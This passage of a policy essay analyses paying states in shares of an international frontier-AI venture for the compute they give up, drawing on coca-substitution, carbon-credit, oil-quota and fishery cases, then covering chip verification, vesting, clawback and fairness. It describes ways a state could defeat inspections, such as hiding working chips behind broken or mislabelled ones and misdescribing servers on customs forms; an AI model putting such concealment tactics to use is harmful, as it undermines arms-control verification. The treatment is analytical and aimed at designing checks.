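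One response is to make the early offer large enough. D expects to gain 4 by building and selling, so it should accept 5 for never starting. The members would save 7 compared with the later deal. But other states would ask for the same payment, and the members can't easily tell which of them could build. A state with a building cost of 15 would lose money even if it were certain to receive 12, so it needs no offer, but it would have an incentive to claim a cost of 8 to get one.

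The members could also require unanimous consent to issue new shares, which would let any existing owner block a payment to D. That would make the cut-off date more believable, but the members could still compensate D with cash or trade concessions. Raising D's costs is more reliable. If controls on chip sales increased the cost of the programme from 8 to 13, even a payment of 12 would not cover it.

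Sanctions can work even if the members eventually give in. Suppose sanctions would make keeping the programme worth −6 to D instead of 4. Halfway between −6 and 20 is 7, which is less than the 8 it cost to build, so D does better not to start. For this to work, D must believe the members would impose the sanctions, which would hurt their own companies too. The members would also need to detect the programme early, because D's bargaining position improves as the programme becomes more dangerous.

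## What happened when states and firms were paid to give things up

Colombia's coca farmers faced a choice similar to State D's. In May 2014, the government and the FARC, a guerrilla army with which it was negotiating peace, announced a future programme to help growers replace coca, the raw material for cocaine, with legal crops. The area under coca then rose from 48,000 hectares in 2013 to a record 171,000 in 2017. Factories, oil exporters and fishing crews have faced similar offers, and some reported higher figures without producing more.

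### Planting coca to qualify for aid

The announcement promised better "material and intangible welfare conditions" for people affected by illicit crops, especially poor farmers living off them, but did not mention cash. Mejía, Prem and Vargas (2019), in *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops*, recount that the government's negotiators realised the promise could mislead farmers, and opposed cash payments for the rest of the talks. But the programme that began in 2017 did pay cash, as farmers who had planted in the hope of money had guessed.

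Mejía and colleagues compared municipalities where farmers had strong and weak reasons to respond to the announcement. They measured those reasons by how well coca grows in a municipality and by its chance of getting the programme, which they predicted from poverty and past coca growing because farmers could have used the same clues. Before the announcement, coca followed similar trends in both kinds of place. Afterwards, a municipality one standard deviation above average in suitability for coca added 0.30 hectares of coca per 1,000 hectares of land, slightly more than the average municipality had before the announcement. A municipality with a 5.5% predicted chance of aid, instead of the average 5%, added 0.14 hectares per 1,000.

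Planting in the most suitable areas had already begun to rise in 2014, before the 2015 suspension of aerial spraying with weedkiller that many politicians blamed instead. It also rose in national parks and other protected areas, where the government had never been allowed to spray. The increase there was 72% of the earlier average, compared with 152% elsewhere, which suggests that park rangers and local institutions discouraged some but not all planting.

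The Tico Times (2015) reported that US and Colombian officials thought the FARC and other armed groups had urged farmers to plant ahead of the aid. Such urging would still be a response to the promised payment. Mejía and colleagues found that allowing for the FARC's presence barely changed their estimates, but that increases were larger where armed groups were already active. Those groups wanted the crop for the drug trade, which may explain why planting stayed high once the programme began.

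The satellite data leave little doubt that coca planting really increased. It is less clear how much of the national increase the announcement caused, because the method compares municipalities and would miss anything that raised planting everywhere.

Each household's package was worth up to 36 million pesos, a little over $10,000, according to a summary of the official evaluation by CESED (2024), a research centre at the Universidad de los Andes. A third was cash and the rest was farm supplies, projects and advice. The amounts did not depend on how much coca a family grew. A fixed payment gives families a strong reason to start growing coca, but no reason to grow more once they have started. The renunciation key would encourage states both to start building frontier AI capability and to build more of it, since they would receive shares for every unit they gave up.

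Presidencia de la República's *Decreto-Ley 896 de 2017* (2017) excluded families who had planted after 10 July 2016. That cut-off was ten months before the decree but almost 26 months after the announcement, so the rule did not exclude anyone for planting in the first two years.

*One step ahead of the law* (2021) estimates that families who joined the programme reduced their coca, but that farmers who planted coca to qualify halved its effectiveness. The programme did harm overall because the government never managed to run it in every region where farmers had heard about it. An AI venture could have the same problem if many governments built up their AI capability in the hope of an offer and the members could buy out only a few.

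The evidence on neighbouring areas conflicts. *One step ahead of the law* finds that coca fell in these areas by about as much as among recipients. CESED reports that coca in surrounding areas rose by 53–56% when families received farm projects and food supplies. The studies examine different parts of the programme, which may explain some of the disagreement.

InSight Crime's *A Death Foretold* reports that 94% of the 99,097 enrolled families had complied with the programme's terms when at least 40,000 had received no payments. By mid-2019, the programme had removed over 30,000 hectares of coca, equal to about a quarter of the increase in cultivation since 2013, and farmers had replanted very little. But only 10% of households received their cash on schedule. By the end of 2022, fewer than 3% of active growers and other landholders in the programme had received the long-term farm projects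 meant to replace their income.

### Producing waste gas to destroy it

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also an ingredient of non-stick plastics. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that destroyed a tonne could therefore earn 11,700 carbon credits, each of which let the buyer emit a tonne of carbon dioxide:

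credits = tonnes of HCFC-22 made × waste rate × 11,700

The waste rate is the amount of HFC-23 produced per tonne of HCFC-22. Managers can reduce it by running the process more carefully, or let it rise. In mid-2011, the type of credit that Russian factories earned was selling for over €10. Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* puts the average cost of destroying HFC-23 and another industrial gas at €0.47 per credit. The table applies these figures to a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year.

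| Waste rate | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits | Revenue | Cost of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 tonnes | 1.17 million | €11.7 million | €0.5 million |
| 1.5% | 150 tonnes | 1.76 million | €17.6 million | €0.8 million |
| 3% | 300 tonnes | 3.51 million | €35.1 million | €1.6 million |

By letting the waste rate rise from 1.5% to 3%, the factory would earn another €17.5 million without selling any more refrigerant.

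Two Russian sites that made HCFC-22 and SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, appear to have generated more waste gas to earn more credits. Their projects initially limited how much waste gas could earn credits. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that the projects dropped those limits in June 2011 and recalculated their credits back to January 2010. Waste gas jumped in the second quarter of 2011 to levels neither site had recorded before, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates rather than more production. The paper found that 28–33 million credits were excessive, or 66–79% of those the sites received while no limits applied.

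Some of the increase may have been falsely reported. The sites sometimes reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated. They also claimed to destroy 93–199 tonnes of SF6 a year, although Russia's official inventory had recorded emissions of only 28–53 tonnes a year before the projects began. Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*.

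The projects also changed their account of what they had done before they could earn credits. Their original documents stated that the sites had already been destroying some HFC-23, but the 2011 versions stated that they had not, which raised the amount of destruction that could earn credits. A different auditing firm approved each account. A state in an AI venture could similarly claim, once shares were at stake, that its old records had understated its computing power.

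Developing countries took part in a separate scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which used historical baselines to try to prevent this problem. According to a note from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), a factory could earn credits only on production up to its highest annual level in 2000–04, and only for a waste rate up to 3% or its own lowest annual rate, whichever was lower. But *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The caps limited what a factory could earn, but a factory that could operate below them still had a reason to produce up to them.

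Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, give a more favourable account of the CDM. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and accept that the rules rewarded factories for some gas that need not have been produced. But the caps also denied credit for some gas that factories would have produced anyway and did destroy. Munnings and colleagues estimate that the two errors nearly cancelled out, leaving total emissions about the same as if the credits had been accurate.

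That is reassuring about the climate, which is affected only by the total, but it would be less reassuring to the owners of an AI venture. If one state got credit for 100,000 chips it would never have bought, and another got no credit for 100,000 it would have bought, the total would be correct but the first state would own too much and the second too little.

### What happened when the rules changed

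The CDM's board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010, and the European Union banned the resulting credits from its carbon market from 2013, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011). The board then adopted a stricter method. Campaigners said in PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue* that the new method cut the credits by two-thirds but did not apply to factories partway through a crediting period. At the meeting where it adopted the stricter method, the board also renewed a project in Ulsan, South Korea, under the old one, allowing the project up to 4.3 million credits.

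Factories had also come to depend on the payments. Climate Control News' *China threatens to vent* reported a warning from an official at China's CDM fund that factories would stop destroying the gas if they could not sell credits. Destroying the gas cost little, but it brought in no income apart from the credits. The Öko-Institut recommended regulation or emissions trading for the long term, and the Chinese government later planned subsidies for new equipment to destroy the gas.

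Regulation might have come sooner without the credits. The CDM paid for destruction only if it went beyond what national law required, so factories would have lost their credits if their government had banned them from releasing HFC-23. The Russian projects' original documents took account of a legal limit on emissions when calculating credits, but the 2011 versions stated that no limit applied.

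### Oil reserves that grew on paper

During the 1980s, several members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, sharply raised their declared oil reserves without announcing discoveries large enough to explain the change. Kuwait was among the first, and Iraq, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela followed. OPEC was limiting each member's output with quotas and had discussed basing them on reserves, so many analysts suspected that governments were exaggerating their reserves to get larger quotas.

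Other explanations are plausible. The foreign companies that ran many of the fields before nationalisation may have given cautious estimates, which the new state companies then corrected. Venezuela also began to count more of its very heavy oil, which is real but expensive to produce. Outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was right because the governments kept most data on individual fields secret. OPEC never followed a published formula based on reserves, so exaggerating them might not have gained a country much.

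Production capacity is harder to fake than reserves, since a government can be asked to show that its wells and pipelines work. But basing quotas on capacity encourages members to drill. The United Arab Emirates spent heavily on new capacity, and in 2021 it held up an agreement until the other producers raised the baseline for its quota. In late 2025, OPEC and its partners agreed to use outside assessments of members' maximum sustainable capacity to set quotas for 2027. These assessments can make false reporting harder, but even an accurate assessment will give a higher figure to a member that has drilled more wells.

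Negotiators of an AI venture would face the same trade-off. If they accept each state's own estimate of its capability, some estimates will probably be too high. If they send inspectors to count chips, a state that wants to inflate its share will have to buy real chips.

### Partial nuclear programmes as leverage

Volpe, who argued for offering allies early inducements, has also studied how states use unfinished nuclear programmes to extract concessions. He finds that more capability does not always bring more leverage. A state with only basic technology cannot convincingly threaten to build a bomb, while a state close to having one cannot easily convince others that it will stop. Both the threat and the promise are more believable when a programme is between these stages.

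His cases include North Korea and Iran. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges, which enrich uranium, before accepting limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Its purpose in installing them is hard to establish. Iran could have wanted a bargaining chip, an option to build a bomb, or fuel for power stations, and it did not have to choose between them while the talks continued.

Volpe's finding seems to conflict with the theory of Bas and Coe, in which deals are most likely early or late. The two partly address different questions, since Bas and Coe ask when a deal is likely and Volpe asks when a state can use its programme to obtain concessions. Both imply that the compensation needed to stop a programme may not rise steadily with the programme's size, although the renunciation key assumes that it does.

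### Catch records and cut-off dates

Many governments have divided fishing rights according to how much each boat or company caught in the past. Crews who expect this have a reason to fish harder, or to keep an unprofitable boat working, to build up a catch record. To discourage this, fishery managers in the United States often announce a control date, after which catches may not count towards a future allocation.

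It is hard to tell how much fishing is done to build a catch record. Crews without secure rights already have a reason to catch fish before others do, and this competition alone could explain a rise in catches before an allocation. Fishers may also over-report or under-report their catches. When New Zealand introduced quotas in the 1980s, some fishers who had under-reported to avoid tax found they had too little catch history to claim.

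An early cut-off date can remove the incentive to inflate a claim before shares are allocated. Alaska's halibut quotas began in 1995 but were based on catches from 1984–90, so nobody could increase their share by fishing harder in the last few years before the quotas began. However, people who entered the fishery after 1990 received no quota for their catches, though some had invested in good faith.

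If fishing boat owners expect another government buyout, they may keep old boats or invest in new ones because the government might eventually pay for them. Buyouts can also attract owners of boats that rarely leave port, in which case removing many boats does little to reduce fishing. Similarly, a state would find it easiest to give up its oldest chips.

When Australia bought newly banned guns from their owners in 1996–97, the authorities also stopped imports and sales of those guns, so owners could not legally stock up and sell them to the government at a profit. They could still buy guns that remained legal, and the national total recovered over the following years. An agreement to buy up today's AI chips would need to cover new designs as well.

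### How AI chips differ

Chips cost far more than coca bushes or waste gas. In the Russian case, a credit sold for more than 20 times the average cost of destroying the gas. In the contest model, one more H100 would bring China equity worth roughly three and a half times the chip's price, not counting the cost of a data centre and power, if the venture were worth $2 trillion and holdings were those of the end of 2025. That return is smaller than the Russian factories could get, but still good.

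Chips are also useful in themselves. A Russian factory had no other use for extra HFC-23, so a sudden jump when the rules changed was strong evidence of its motive. Coca sells whether or not the government pays farmers to remove it, which is partly why Colombians still argue about what caused the surge. A surge in AI chips would be even harder to interpret, because the world's stock tripled in 2025 when nobody was offering shares for them. If Chinese companies were going to triple their holdings in a year anyway and instead increased them 3.3-fold, the extra chips would amount to about 350,000 H100-equivalents but could easily pass for normal growth.

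Researchers would have few ways to separate the two. Mejía and colleagues could compare about 1,100 municipalities, whereas only a handful of states have frontier AI programmes. A government could also justify its build-up by citing, for example, demand for AI services or national security, and that justification might be partly true.

Some kinds of build-up would be easier to recognise. A state that wanted chips only for the count would look for the highest rated speed per dollar, even if the chips had too little memory to be much use. It might leave them idle, or keep obsolete ones it would normally scrap. Such chips would be the closest equivalent to the Russian waste gas, and inspectors could look for them by checking how much they had been used.

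A shortage of chips would slow a build-up, but it might not make it harmless. A farmer can plant coca without taking any from a neighbour, but when chip factories are already working at full capacity, a state that buys 100,000 extra chips mostly takes them from other buyers. The world's total would grow by less than the state's holdings. If the other buyers were in member states, though, those members would lose shares both because the buying state held more chips and because they held fewer.

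Delay would matter more for AI than it did in Colombia. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, it would grow nearly elevenfold in 26 months, the time between Colombia's announcement and its cut-off. Governments should therefore announce the baseline date no later than they announce the shares. Even a vague promise could start a build-up, since Colombian farmers responded to one that did not mention cash.

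A late baseline would also discourage governments from limiting AI on their own. Suppose a state became worried about accidents and closed half of its frontier data centres a year before the count. If shares were allocated by what each state held at the count, it would lose about half of the capability for which it could claim shares, just as factories would have lost their credits if their government had banned the release of HFC-23. If the baseline date were already in the past, the state could close the data centres immediately and still receive full credit for them.

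## Checking the surrender and releasing the shares

Setting the baseline date in the past lets a state close data centres early and still get credit for them, but it also lets a state claim chips that inspectors can no longer count. Inspectors would therefore have to check what each state used to have as well as what it has now. The shares also need to be released on a timetable, because either the state or the venture can break its promise years after the count.

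### Claiming too much and hiding the rest

Under the renunciation key, a state gains by overstating the capability it started with. A state that cheats on an arms-control treaty usually declares too few weapons instead, because the treaty limits how many it may have. In the original three-state example, B had 400,000 H100-equivalents, kept 100,000 and received 30% of the venture. If B claimed to have had 500,000, its share would rise to 36.4%, while A's would fall from 60% to 54.5%.

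B may also want to hide chips for a secret programme. But B can't surrender chips it has hidden, so hiding them reduces its share under the key. If it hides 50,000, it has only 250,000 to hand over and its share falls to 26.3%. This penalty, which a simple limit on chips lacks, gives states at least some reason to be honest.

But B can avoid the penalty by telling both lies at once. It hides 50,000 working chips and fills the gap with 50,000 broken or mislabelled ones. If inspectors only count boxes, B gets its full 30% and keeps the secret programme.

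### Declarations and old records

Each state would first declare its chips, ideally by model, serial number, site and installation date. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through such declarations. States could make them now, without new technology.

The best evidence of chips that are already gone is a record made before shares were on offer. Cloud companies' billing records show what hardware they had and how many hours it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms and classes these records as usable today. However, each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out chips that other companies run on their own premises. A state that wants to close a data centre before the agreement should invite outsiders to count the chips first.

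### Checking against sales and customs data

Sales data can expose both lies. If a country declares far more chips than chipmakers sold to it, some may be invented or smuggled, and if it declares far fewer, it may be hiding some. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

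Customs data can help inspectors check claims about smuggled chips. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China, a gap Juniewicz finds consistent with large-scale smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If China claimed credit for chips that came through Malaysia, inspectors could treat that number as a rough ceiling and ask for more evidence for claims above it.

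The comparison can't show who owns the chips, which models they are or whether they still work. Some of the gap could also have innocent causes, such as servers that passed through a third country or contained no AI chips. The comparison is useful partly because Chinese importers had no shares to gain from what they reported. Once shares depended on import records, an importer could exaggerate its imports.

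Smugglers also put false descriptions on customs forms, so the servers they ship might never appear in a country's figures for server exports. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 server units declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that another shipment of servers had been described as electric components.

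Records of individual shipments give more detail but cover much less trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade data.

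Inspectors can also compare chip imports with the chips found on site. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Malaysia might claim the missing 50,000 because they entered the country, and China might claim them if they ended up there. A shared list of serial numbers would prevent both countries from getting credit for the same chips. The missing chips may also account for part of the gap in the trade data, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

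### Counting, testing and sealing

Physical counts depend more on access than on technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Inspectors should visit all of a state's declared sites at about the same time, so that nobody can move the same chips between sites.

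To catch fakes, inspectors can run a standard program on a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips is fake, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

chance of finding a fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If B mixes 50,000 fakes into the 300,000 chips it hands over, a random sample of 30 has a 99.6% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are fake, inspectors need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. Overclaiming is therefore fairly easy to detect, as long as states get credit only for chips they can present for inspection.

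Destruction and custody are also possible now. Inspectors can match each chip's serial number to the original count, then watch workers crush the chip or seal it in a room with cameras. Sealed chips need continued checks, but cutting the power to a whole building is simple. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown the reliable fallback when other monitoring leaves doubts.

### Finding what a state has hidden

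Concealment is much harder to detect, especially at small sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

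Inspectors can't rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 could do a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, which is 300 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

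The search gets easier over time if the parties control new chips from the factory onwards, because hidden sites then can't grow or replace old equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such control feasible today because so few companies make advanced chips. Interviews and whistleblower protection would also help, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to work for many kinds of agreement.

### Monitoring the chips that remain

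Each state in the example keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents for ordinary uses, and someone has to check that it doesn't train frontier models on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the possible methods by whether they work on the chip, work elsewhere in the data centre or rely on staff.

Some methods already work when the data centre's operator cooperates. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work. Power meters can reveal a large, steady load but can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling.

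Restricting the connections between chips seems more promising. Inspectors could allow chips to communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with anything outside their group. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but not to train efficiently across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

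Other methods need years of work. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared job to see whether the results match, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. Chips could also count their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. One design for a secure processor that monitors an AI chip might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could test it within two years and then fit it to existing chips.

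Until then, the agreement would depend on inspectors inside data centres. If they can't tell what some of the permitted chips are doing, the state should have to switch those chips off.

### Releasing the shares over time

Chips stay useful for frontier work for about four years, so a permanent share could overpay for them. If B surrendered its chips, took its 30% and left after a year, the venture would pay it forever for one year of restraint. While B stays, it keeps giving up the freedom to replace its chips, so it makes sense to release the shares as it continues to comply, which is called vesting.

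Suppose B receives 6 of its 30 percentage points once inspectors have confirmed the surrender, and another 4 at the end of each of the next six years. If it cheats, it loses everything not yet released, along with any shares released within the previous three years. Taking back released shares is called clawback. A state that considers cheating will compare what it expects to lose with what it expects to gain:

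expected loss = chance of detection × (unreleased shares + shares open to clawback)

The table assumes an 80% chance of detection.

| End of year | Released | Not yet released | Open to clawback | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| 4 | 22 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

If restarting its programme is worth 10 points to B, the schedule deters it for most of the six years, but not at the end of year 6. Without clawback, B's expected loss would already be down to 6.4 points by the end of year 4. A longer schedule only postpones the problem, so keeping B compliant indefinitely requires at least 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 points to remain open to clawback. If the chance of detection were 25%, B would have to risk 40 points, which is more than its whole award.

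A state caught overclaiming needs to lose more than it gained. Suppose B gained 6.4 points by claiming 100,000 chips it never had, and inspectors have an even chance of finding out. If B only has to return the 6.4 points when caught, it still gains on average. It would have to lose about 13 points in total, including those 6.4, for the lie to be unprofitable.

Clawback also gives the other members a reason to accuse B. If they find B guilty after three years, B loses 24 percentage points. If the venture then cancels those shares, A's stake rises from 60% to 79%. The forfeited shares should instead go to a party that has no part in the decision, such as a pool for countries that never had a frontier programme.

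An accused state shouldn't control the decision either. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto decisions by the technical body. If the venture copied that rule for clawback, either country could block its own punishment. Independent arbitrators would be better, with fixed penalties for clear violations such as an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

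### If a state leaves or the venture fails

The agreement also has to specify what B gets back if it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reviews treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval forces and the environment. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most of the rules on ending or leaving concern a single state that wants to leave. For AI, the paper recommends four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre to be built so far took about that long, so members could still respond if a state outside the agreement started to catch up.

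In a joint venture, four months may be too short for the members that stay. A state with sealed chips could be ready to train by the time it left. The table shows one possible set of rules. It assumes that B sealed its chips and had received 18 points when something went wrong after three years.

| What happens | B's shares | B's AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| B withdraws with notice | Keeps 18 without votes, and gets no dividends while it runs a frontier programme | May unseal its chips when the notice ends |
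| Arbitrators find that B cheated | Keeps 6 | Stays within its allowance |
| The venture stops paying B | Receives all 30 immediately | May unseal its chips immediately |
| The venture fails | Receives 30% of whatever is left after debts | May restore the 300,000 H100-equivalents it gave up |

Stopping dividends to a state that leaves prevents the venture from financing a rival. Taking all of that state's shares would be a stronger deterrent, but it might also make states reluctant to join, since they could later change their minds about AI's risks and benefits and want to leave.

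Suppose the venture fails when it has 4 million H100-equivalents, although the three states gave up only 1 million. Dividing the chips by shares would give B 1.2 million, four times what it surrendered, and the race would restart with far more compute than before. The agreement could instead return only as much as each state gave up and sell the other 3 million for monitored, ordinary uses.

### Whether the venture will keep paying

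Vesting protects the venture but puts B at risk. After one year, B has surrendered all 300,000 chips and received only 10 of its 30 points. The state that hosts the venture might then withhold the other 20, or ignore the shares B already has.

The host will keep releasing B's share as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise. Suppose the host would gain 30 by withholding the share but lose 50 if the other members responded with sanctions and rival programmes. It would then keep releasing the share. If powerful AI later makes the host less dependent on trade and reduces that loss to 20, it will withhold the share.

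Phased surrender limits how much B can lose at any one time. B could give up 50,000 chips in each of six steps and receive 5 points after each one. It would never be owed more than 5 points, but it could continue frontier work for years. Sealing all the chips on the first day and leaving them in B's territory would stop the work sooner, and B could still restart it if it stopped receiving the points it was owed.

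That threat weakens as the chips age and the venture grows. If the venture starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and doubles its compute every year, B's sealed chips fall from 30% of the venture's compute to less than 2% in four years. B should therefore get its shares early, while it still has some leverage. The other members should rely on clawback rather than slow release to deter B from cheating.

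In escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and hands it over if one side breaks the agreement. Suppose the venture is worth $2 trillion and pays dividends of 5% a year. B's 30% stake is then worth $600 billion and pays $30 billion a year. A bank in a neutral country could hold three years of B's dividends, or $90 billion, and pay them to B if the venture stopped paying. This would help with a temporary dispute, but a host might be willing to lose $90 billion to keep $600 billion.

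The venture could also spread its data centres among the members. If 30% of its compute were in B, B could switch off that compute if it wasn't paid, but the host could continue with the other 70% as long as it had a copy of the models. B could also seize the site for its own programme. In the example of a venture with 4 million H100-equivalents, that would give B four times what it had surrendered.

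Shared control would be stronger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. A host that cheated B would then risk losing use of the whole venture. However, B could also use its key to demand a larger share. Ansari places enforcement built into chips among the least mature mechanisms, so for now members would mostly have to rely on people at the power switches, in buildings that the host's police or army could enter.

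If the venture gained overwhelming power, phased surrender and escrow would fail, because the host could ignore a restarted programme and write off the money. Treaties and sanctions would fail for the same reason. Dispersed data centres and shared keys might work a little longer, but not if the host could copy the models and run them on chips without locks. These two safeguards are most useful before the venture becomes that powerful, while members can still stop it from going further.

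The members could therefore require every keyholder's consent before each much larger training run, and B could refuse until the venture released the shares it owed B. This works until the last run, which would give the host overwhelming power. After that B would have nothing left to withhold, so if it expected the host to stop honoring its shares, it would refuse consent for that run. B might agree if it received something the host couldn't take back, such as its own copy of the resulting model, but then another state would have the dangerous capability the venture was supposed to contain.

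## Is it fair to pay states by what they give up?

The division of ownership might be unjust even if inspectors counted every chip correctly and the venture honoured every share. The renunciation key gives the largest shares to the states that built the most frontier AI and nothing to states that never built any, even though the members now consider frontier AI too dangerous to build separately.

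Philosophers have argued about a similar rule for greenhouse gases called grandfathering, which gives countries future emission rights according to how much they emitted in the past. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* reports that philosophers have overwhelmingly rejected the defences of this rule. The few defences that exist still help to show which parts of the renunciation key have a moral basis.

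### The case for the key

The simplest argument is that states should get compensation for what they lose. Suppose that in the original three-state example, each state loses $15 billion for every 10,000 H100-equivalents it gives up, and the venture is worth $1.2 trillion.

| State | Loss | Share under the key | An equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 billion | $720 billion | $400 billion |
| B | $450 billion | $360 billion | $400 billion |
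| C | $150 billion | $120 billion | $400 billion |

Under the key, every state recovers 80% of its loss. With equal shares, A would end up $500 billion worse off and C $250 billion better off.

Each state's remaining loss is therefore proportional to what it gives up, regardless of what it can afford. If A's economy is ten times the size of C's, C's remaining loss of $30 billion is a heavier burden than A's $180 billion.

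Other countries also benefit when a capable state stops developing frontier AI. If an accident is most likely in A's data centres, closing them makes people safer everywhere, so it seems fair for the others to bear some of the cost. This argument is weaker if A had a duty to stop anyway. Parents don't owe a driver anything for slowing down near a school, even though it makes their children safer.

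A further argument is that companies and governments built their data centres under rules that allowed it, and made plans that depended on using them. In *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) argue that it can be reasonable, and even morally permissible with major qualifications, for people in rich countries to expect to keep emitting far more than a just amount per person. In *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* (2014), they add that frustrating this expectation would significantly harm these people.

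Not every disappointed expectation justifies special treatment. Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Legitimate Expectations*, suggest that such treatment might be justified when the disappointment would undermine people's ability to plan, infringe their basic moral rights or be extremely costly for them. They also think people should get notice so they can adjust. Closing frontier laboratories would be extremely costly for some investors and employees, but most citizens could live much as before if ordinary AI services continued. The strongest claims to special treatment therefore belong to particular people and companies, but the shares would go to governments.

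### Claims based on past use

Simon Caney, a political philosopher, wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. Bovens (2011) quotes this remark in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, then defends grandfathering using John Locke's account of how people come to own land. In Locke's account, people may fence off part of a common as long as they leave "enough and as good" for everyone else and take no more than they can use. Once there is too little left for everyone, the fencing stops and people keep what they have, even if some have a lot and others nothing. Bovens argues that countries acquired claims on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases in much the same way.

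For AI, the common resource would be the amount of frontier AI the world can safely tolerate. The first large data centres used up little of it, so other states could still build their own. By this reasoning, a state has a claim for what it built while there was room and put to good use, but not for chips it added later or left idle. This gives the parties a moral reason to choose an early baseline, as well as the practical one of discouraging build-up. But nobody knows whether the room has run out, or when. Bovens admits he doesn't know the equivalent date for the atmosphere either.

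Bovens also thinks that past use is only one consideration. If America's emissions per person were once a hundred times India's, fixing that ratio forever would border on "moral madness". Somebody who can't get a licence for a pleasure boat on a crowded lake can find another hobby, but a country without emission rights may stay poor. He therefore weighs early investments against later excess pollution, waste, equality and the needs of developing countries, and ends up with unequal rights that gradually converge.

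Whether a share in an AI venture is more like a boat licence or an emission right depends on what the venture does for states that own none of it. If those states can use its models cheaply and reliably, they lose only some dividends. If they can't, they may fall behind in medicine, industry and defence, and dividing shares by past capability becomes much harder to defend.

Meyer and Sanklecha (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, think the Lockean argument fails and defend grandfathering by appealing to luck instead. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, argues that a country's past emissions are some reason to give it more, because its people have usually come to depend on them, but that other reasons may outweigh this one. His argument avoids claims about ownership.

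In Knight's main example, two equally rich countries emit 10 tonnes and 5 tonnes and must together cut their emissions to 10. If they got equal emission rights, the higher emitter would cut 5 tonnes and the lower one none. Knight would give them something like 6 tonnes and 4, so they would cut 4 tonnes and 1. When a rich country shares the rights with a poor one, the poor country gets more because it needs them more. He suggests the rich country might get 4 tonnes out of 10 if its past emissions were high and 3 if they were low.

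If the parties used those proportions to divide the venture, having a programme to close would raise a rich state's share from 30% to 40%. The renunciation key would raise it from 0% to 100%, because the poor state has nothing to give up. Knight's argument therefore supports counting renounced capability as one factor among several, mainly to distinguish between states that are about equally rich. The argument also holds only if closing a programme makes life harder for ordinary people, which is less obvious for a frontier laboratory than for a country where everybody drives to work.

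### Rewarding the states that created the danger

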